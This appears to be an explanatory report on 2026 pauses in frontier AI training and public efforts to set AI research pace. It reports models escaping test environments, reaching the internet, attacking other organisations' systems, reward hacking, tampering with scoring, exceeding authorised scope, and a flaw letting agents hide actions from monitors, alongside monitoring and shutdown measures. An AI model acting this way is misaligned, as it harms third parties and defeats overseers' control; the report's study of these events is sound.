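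OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming and decided for itself when it had met them. The conditions were mostly about security and monitoring. OpenAI wanted to harden its research environments, attack them itself to find weaknesses, and monitor more of what its models did. Before resuming the largest run, it also wanted evidence from smaller ones that the models behaved well and the safeguards worked. It restarted that run on 28 August, saying the new requirements were in place. As of 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

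Two days later OpenAI released Astra. It had given the model the hardest tasks from the evaluation that led to the attack, along with tempting chances to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none. Little of this improvement can be due to the pause, since OpenAI describes it as the culmination of several long-running projects.

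### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic at first seemed to take the opposite position. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 30 July it had disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers because an outside tester had mistakenly left an evaluation connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which the Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

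Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. It resumed the internal evaluations after installing a program that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. The outside evaluations resumed under new practices that Anthropic asked every tester to adopt, including a sealed environment, explicit limits in the instructions and live monitoring.

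Anthropic also halted reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. An environment here is a set of practice tasks with a way of scoring them. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better version of the monitoring program. Anthropic did not report stopping its other training or its internal use of its models, and it released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

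The company had slowed down earlier in the year without any public incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

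### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error, got onto the internet and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI responded by halting the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, a broader pause than the one in August. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

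OpenAI had said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It tested them by having teams of its own agents try to break out. After July, it had cut most connections a model might use to reach the internet, but kept some for jobs such as logging. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services". They escaped from closed environments, moved between systems and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from.

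OpenAI fixed the problems the agents found and improved its monitoring and its ability to shut down a run. It then claimed only, in a statement quoted by The Tribune, that the agents had found no easy way to get online that its monitoring would have missed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI intends to keep it that way until it has adequate safeguards.

In October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood, reported several new weaknesses from a trial review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

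OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, according to Reuters, that the company had shelved the model's planned October public release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest case of a company withholding a product it had planned to sell, though the condition for releasing it is vague.

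### Safety cases before training

While its own training was still paused, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for all developers. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. The August and September pauses began after something had gone wrong, whereas requiring a safety case would hold up a run until somebody had shown that it could go ahead.

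The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed guidelines. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating and keep automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought. They would track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set limits at which training must stop, and keep records that nobody can alter. Monitors would automatically pause a run before it did harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model trained according to them could still cause trouble once employees or customers used it.

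OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft. By November it said it had introduced them. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. How strict a safety case is depends on who can reject it, and so far that person works for or helps to govern the organisation that wants to train the model.

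### What had resumed by December

By December 2026 both companies had resumed their main training runs. Neither appears to have announced whether all the smaller runs and high-risk environments had restarted. GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased, as far as is publicly known, and Anthropic had postponed its next model until January. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company said was unrelated to safety incidents.

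Customers had several new models to choose from in the meantime. Reuters and 9to5Google reported that during OpenAI's 11-day pause alone, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Customers also had OpenAI's Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes its training run as OpenAI's largest yet, on more than 100,000 chips.

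### Why the companies stopped

No authority appears to have ordered any of these halts. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training, a step it had already taken.

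Official inquiries probably had little to do with the first pause. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, but by then the company had restarted its largest run. On 30 September, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The companies may therefore have known of the inquiry when they paused, but no public evidence connects it to the pause. Both inquiries could have made OpenAI more careful in September.

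Public exposure is a better explanation. OpenAI had warning signs for weeks but did not stop its frontier training until its agents had broken into a company that noticed and told the public. The embarrassment and the seriousness of the attack are hard to separate because both came at once. The September incident helps a little to separate them, because OpenAI stopped more than it had in August even though it discovered that breakout itself and the known harm was slight. Perhaps it had learned how dangerous a small escape could be, but it also knew how damaging a second public failure would be.

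OpenAI's report also led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the three cases it disclosed on 30 July. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during another misconfigured evaluation. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

The companies also had their own reasons to stop. Anthropic's freeze in April came before any of the disclosures, and a model that cheats in training is both more dangerous and a worse product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar decision. The company suspended employees' access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways existing tests had not caught, then restored limited access with new tests and closer monitoring.

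Staff influence is harder to judge. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI development, but Anthropic had made its first changes because of the incidents. At OpenAI, three of the employees who pressed hardest for safety commitments lost their jobs around the time training resumed. Customers seem to have had the least influence. They could keep using the released models, and OpenAI warned them that its new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

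Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down as a whole, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. The pauses partly support his view, because two fierce competitors stopped profitable work without a common rule. But they stopped only for weeks, and *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for short delays that also improve the product, and much weaker for a danger that would take a year to fix.

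### Delay or a change of direction?

No company is known to have given up a capability because of the pauses. OpenAI restarted the same large run it had paused, and Anthropic resumed most of its training with repaired tasks. The pauses delayed research but did not redirect it, judging only by the models the companies were trying to build.

The work around those models did change. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards safety, and the best evidence for it is OpenAI's new monitoring system. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything suspicious to more powerful monitors. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

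That cost could exceed the cost of the pauses. If the number of chips is fixed, a 20 per cent overhead means that every 120 units of computing now produce 100 units of work, so output falls by a sixth. Over a year, that is equivalent to stopping the monitored work for almost nine weeks. The two pauses together lasted 25 days. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing in this way and the overhead varies a good deal between tasks.)

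Removing internet access also changes how models are trained. An agent that will later browse the web presumably has to practise on stored or simulated pages, which somebody has to build. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this "building an offline world". Companies might have invested in such training anyway, because it is easier to repeat and control, but probably not so suddenly.

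Anthropic's research also changed. To test whether flawed training tasks could explain incidents like those of the summer, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its closed environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The original model and several of Anthropic's public ones did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment gives developers a practical reason to spend more on checking training tasks, though it doesn't prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents. Anthropic has also added pre-release tests for this kind of misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise that nobody can solve within the rules.

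Much of this work had started before July, so the incidents were not its only cause. Anthropic had already rebuilt its training environments in the spring, and OpenAI already monitored its largest runs. The attack led the companies to extend these practices to work they had considered less risky. It is too early to know how long the changes will last. Nothing yet prevents OpenAI from dropping the monitoring or reconnecting its training to the internet when it decides its models are safe enough.

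## Public attempts to set the pace of AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop training in 2026 and when to resume. For the public to make that decision, voters would have to want slower development and care enough to vote on it. A legislature would then have to pass a rule that affected how a laboratory uses its researchers and chips. The United States is the best place to trace this process, because most frontier developers are headquartered there and the country held national elections in November 2026.

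### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI development to be slower or more careful, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In September 2025, Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (Gold 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The question states the trade-off, which makes the answer more convincing, but it also mentions data security, which people may want whatever they think of AI research.

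A year later, a Quinnipiac University poll found that nearly three quarters of voters would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI development. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), the pollster Tim Malloy paraphrases the choice as one between someone who is "into the guardrails and slow it down a bit" and someone who is "more go, go, go". If the actual question was similar, voters who wanted rules but no delay had to pick the first candidate.

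CNBC's pollsters came closest to asking about research itself. In October 2026, 52 per cent of 1,000 registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32 per cent wanted them to continue so that the country would not fall behind China, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*. Support seems to shrink from a large majority to a narrow one when people must choose between a complete stop and competing with China, though the polls are not strictly comparable. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, 55 per cent wanted development to continue and 27 per cent wanted a pause.

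Few people base their vote on AI. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. These results are compatible because voters can call several issues crucial but name only one as the most important. A politician who ignores AI may therefore lose few votes, even if this annoys most voters.

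### The November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, according to Associated Press race calls reported in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). They took seven Senate seats from Republicans and had at least 54 of the 100 by the next morning, with two races undecided (International Business Times, *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms*, 2026). AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* lists high prices, the Iran war and corruption as voters' main frustrations, so the result was hardly a mandate on AI.

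Two rival networks tried to make AI a bigger issue in the midterm elections. Public First, funded by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others who want stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 candidates it backed won seats in Congress. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others who want lighter rules, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which also reports that many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and had little record on AI. The win rates are therefore weak evidence of what voters think of regulation.

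Public First and its rival fought most directly over Alex Bores, who designed New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and its rival spent $8 million opposing him, but he lost a Democratic primary in June. However, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who were behind AI laws in California and Colorado, will both enter the House in January. They can write a bill that would affect an AI laboratory, which few members of Congress could do without help.

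### Votes on data centres

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects (Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent in favour. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it (The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot*, 2026). Many other measures were milder, such as a 180-day moratorium or a cap on electricity use. About half of all the measures were in Ohio, so the results are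 weaker evidence of national opinion than the totals suggest.

Most opponents were voting on concerns other than AI research. When survey researchers asked 1,000 Americans in August why they opposed data centres, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry (Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 2026). A company can satisfy most of these objections by building elsewhere.

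The measures have also had little effect on the supply of computing power so far. More than 300 local bans nationwide have delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. State law often protects projects that already have approval. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott announced a halt to new permits, but the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some.

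The most common cap in the Midwest, 25 megawatts, would still allow serious research. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a building under the cap could run nearly 18,000 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 similar chips. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts.

Enough such votes could eventually make chips scarce, which would slow research a little everywhere and favour whoever already has data centres. National Law Review notes that limits on new centres protect existing ones from competition and may let their owners charge higher rents. A shortage might also have an effect that Kansas voters did not choose, by pushing researchers towards methods that need fewer chips, as happened with the Chinese developers.

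### What Congress can and cannot do

A national law could apply to research directly, but it would have to get past the Senate filibuster and a possible presidential veto. Senators can use the filibuster to block most bills unless 60 of them vote to end debate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts 56 seats that Democrats will hold, so they would need four Republicans. If President Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everybody votes. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold about 250 House seats, around 40 House Republicans. Trump told a podcast that he would "become Mr. Veto", though he added that the two sides would probably make deals at some point.

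Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get past the filibuster. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have called for action on AI. But Wiblin doubts that a useful bill could survive a veto at today's level of concern, even though he would welcome one.

Congress can still pass measures that nearly everybody supports without having to override a veto. Wiblin suggests a duty to protect model weights from theft, tighter export controls on China and perhaps protection for whistleblowers. A rule that companies must secure their models before training stronger ones would delay research at any company that could not comply. Congress can also attach conditions to the bills that fund the government, which a president finds hard to refuse. But frontier developers, unlike most biologists, are privately funded, so Congress can use a budget bill to fund more government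 testing of models but not to slow developers by cutting their research grants. Senators can also refuse to confirm nominees whose views on AI they dislike.

Hearings may matter most in the next two years, because either chamber of Congress can summon company staff and documents without the president's consent. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey promising to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Wiblin would ask OpenAI for the experiments behind its claims about looped transformers, and would ask all the large developers what they are training now and with how much compute. A hearing can't order anybody to stop training, but it could add to what the public knows about these companies, much of which has come from leaks and the companies' own reports.

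In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using them for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost a customer, but the order only affected access to finished models. The company could still train whatever models it wanted, and no researcher had to change projects.

### Attempts to slow down by agreement

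No law is in prospect, and most efforts to slow research have come from the industry. In July, employees, including some of Anthropic's leaders, signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry and then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump opposed it, as did Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips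 needed for faster research.

Two and a half weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord, a short voluntary agreement to monitor themselves. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may train it. Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the document as a "constitution", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Trump opposes binding rules, so he is unlikely to use the force to slow AI development.

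After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither side agreed to limit research. That is not unusual for a first step, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first limits on nuclear missiles nine years later, though that is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

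### Embedded evaluators, as promised and as agreed

Outsiders can't enforce a slowdown unless they can observe it, so Amodei's other two steps depend on his first. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its staff and internal systems. Anthropic promised evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on the day Amodei's essay came out.

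On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall well short of the promise. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which OpenAI says is a narrower task than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer visit planned for early 2027. Goodfire will study the insides of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks is closer to contract work.

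The evaluators have less access than an employee, who can read the company's internal messages and question any colleague. They can't read Slack, where much of the company's discussion takes place, and OpenAI limits whom they may interview. Each agreement also fixes the subject in advance, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information from the report. OpenAI can't remove material simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs OpenAI's written confirmation or independent proof before it can publish anything it learned only from talking to staff.

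The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn consider this a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni said that in the week he left, outside auditors had been bargaining over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them the same access as employees. The three are in dispute with the company, but the published terms support their view. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase and says it is meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge. After several recent security failures, the company has reason to limit who sees its source code, but a pledge of "employee-level access" should have mentioned such limits.

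### METR's report on research speed

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an outsider with good access can learn a lot, though the public may get to read little of it. From mid-August to late October, METR examined whether Anthropic's research was getting faster and how much of the change was due to AI. It saw test results for unreleased models and data on training and compute, and interviewed about 15 key employees.

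Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If research now runs at twice its old speed, it would run at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help.

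The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on other tasks. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. In informal polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A person who writes code 12 times faster may also still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

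METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz extrapolates that AI will be able to improve itself without people in less than a year. He calls the extrapolation naive, and it assumes that the parts of research people still do will be as easy to automate as the rest.

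Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is probably true, which is a problem for anyone who wants public oversight of the pace. A government could get around this by reading the full report in confidence, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena it.

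In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its August report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the company's own warning line, at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR thought the public version of that report understated the acceleration, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the line.

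Crossing the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own development by then. A measurement affects the pace of research only if someone has agreed beforehand to stop at a certain reading.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI proposed such an agreement in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict each next token in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning and other methods to bring out the abilities it has acquired. Pachocki believes surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining.

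The usual measure of prediction is log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pN)

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which they have not trained on. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37 per cent and GPT-4 one of 40 per cent. The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent.

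Pachocki reports that large changes in ability came with these small steps, and that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which score. He expects more such changes between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about one half. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a certain score until they can understand and monitor their models better, for example with a successor to reading the chain of thought. They would then set the next limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

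A clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it stays equally strict as training becomes more efficient. If researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the chips, a compute limit lets them build a better one, while a perplexity limit still caps models at the same perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers a perplexity limit for this reason.

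But perplexity doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from teaching models to reason. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. It would also have given OpenAI a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which models learned to cheat and break out of their test environments. Pachocki admits the gap and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but he does not specify them.

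Comparing companies is also difficult. Developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, objected that their scores are not directly comparable. He still supported the effort, and HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored one of its own models at 0.819 on the test OpenAI uses. A common test text would solve part of the problem if nobody trained on it. An evaluator would also have to check unreleased models, which would require much better access than OpenAI has granted so far.

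### Bans and a draft treaty

Some people want a ban rather than a limit on the pace of research. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The demand is easy to explain, and Wiblin expects campaigners to rally around it after the next serious incident. It would be difficult to turn into law because a superintelligence, unlike a mirror bacterium, can't be recognised until somebody has built one, so a ban has to forbid the steps that might lead to one.

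The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, tried to specify those steps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitors those above 10²². People could keep using safe existing models. The limit would prevent anyone from training a model similar to DeepSeek's V3 from scratch, because V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations (about 250 billion for each of 14.8 trillion tokens).

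To check compliance, governments would track AI chips from the factory on and put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a registered building that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ calculations, so a group hiding a smaller cluster could do little with it. These checks are the most practical part of the draft, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

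Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years 10²⁴ calculations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ now, and that is more than Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. MIRI therefore also wants to prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. The ban would cover much of what academics publish on efficient training, as well as the work of frontier developers.

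Limits on compute can restrict some of this research, because new algorithms need testing, often on large models, and the AI systems that METR credits with most of Anthropic's acceleration also run on chips. A laboratory with 16 chips could not run thousands of automated researchers, but it could still work out ideas on paper and test them on small models. To detect such work, the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence services, interviews with researchers, and inspections when somebody raises a suspicion. These methods might expose a programme with hundreds of staff but would probably miss a team of five. The Soviet Union hid a far larger programme while bound by the Biological Weapons Convention, although that treaty did not provide for inspections.

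MIRI acknowledges that governments lack the political will for such an agreement and that technical progress could weaken it. Wiblin guesses that even overriding a veto in Congress would take another event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. He wants people to draft good laws now because legislators will have little time after such an event and may want to punish the companies more than to make AI safe. A detailed draft treaty is useful preparation even if nobody signs it in its present form.

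### Objections to slowing research

The most common objection is that China would overtake a country that slowed down. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones, so an American pause of a year could give up the lead. This is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause, but it carries little weight against a treaty that binds both countries. The same concern would also justify a short pause to secure model weights, because a lead is of little use if the other side can steal it, as Wiblin thinks China may already be doing. Neither government knows whether the other would keep to an agreement, which is why supporters of a treaty put so much effort into tracking chips.

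Delay would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI. If a stronger model would lead to a cancer drug in 2029, a three-year halt would mean the deaths of patients whom the drug could have saved. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when regulators did not allow challenge trials of covid vaccines. MIRI's draft keeps existing models in use, and scientists have barely begun to exploit those, so the loss would at first be smaller than the objection suggests, but it would grow each year. Whether delay is worth this loss depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay reduces the risk, and nobody has a reliable figure for either. Americans seem to see both the danger and the benefits. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction, while 50 per cent said AI was good for them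 personally.

Others worry about who would hold the power. An authority that decides who may use more than 16 chips could favour its friends, and governments might exempt their own armies. The companies with the best models when the ban began would keep their advantage, as the owners of existing data centres do under the local limits. The Cato Institute fears that smaller businesses would suffer most from a shortage of computing capacity. Supporters reply that unrestricted development also concentrates power, since only a handful of companies can afford to take part. They are right, but a private monopoly can lose its position to a competitor, a risk that a treaty body does not face. A treaty would therefore need courts, open records and an expiry date.

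The hardest objection to answer is that the treaty would restrict free inquiry, because the provision that closes its largest gap also forbids people to think about certain problems and publish the results. American courts would probably resist such a ban. In the encryption disputes of the 1990s, a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code could be protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. Biologists accept limits on dangerous experiments, and AI researchers could accept similar limits on large training runs, which are closer to building something than to writing about it, but a ban on mathematical ideas would go much further. A treaty without that ban would intrude less on universities, but its compute limits would have to fall every few years to keep up with new discoveries.
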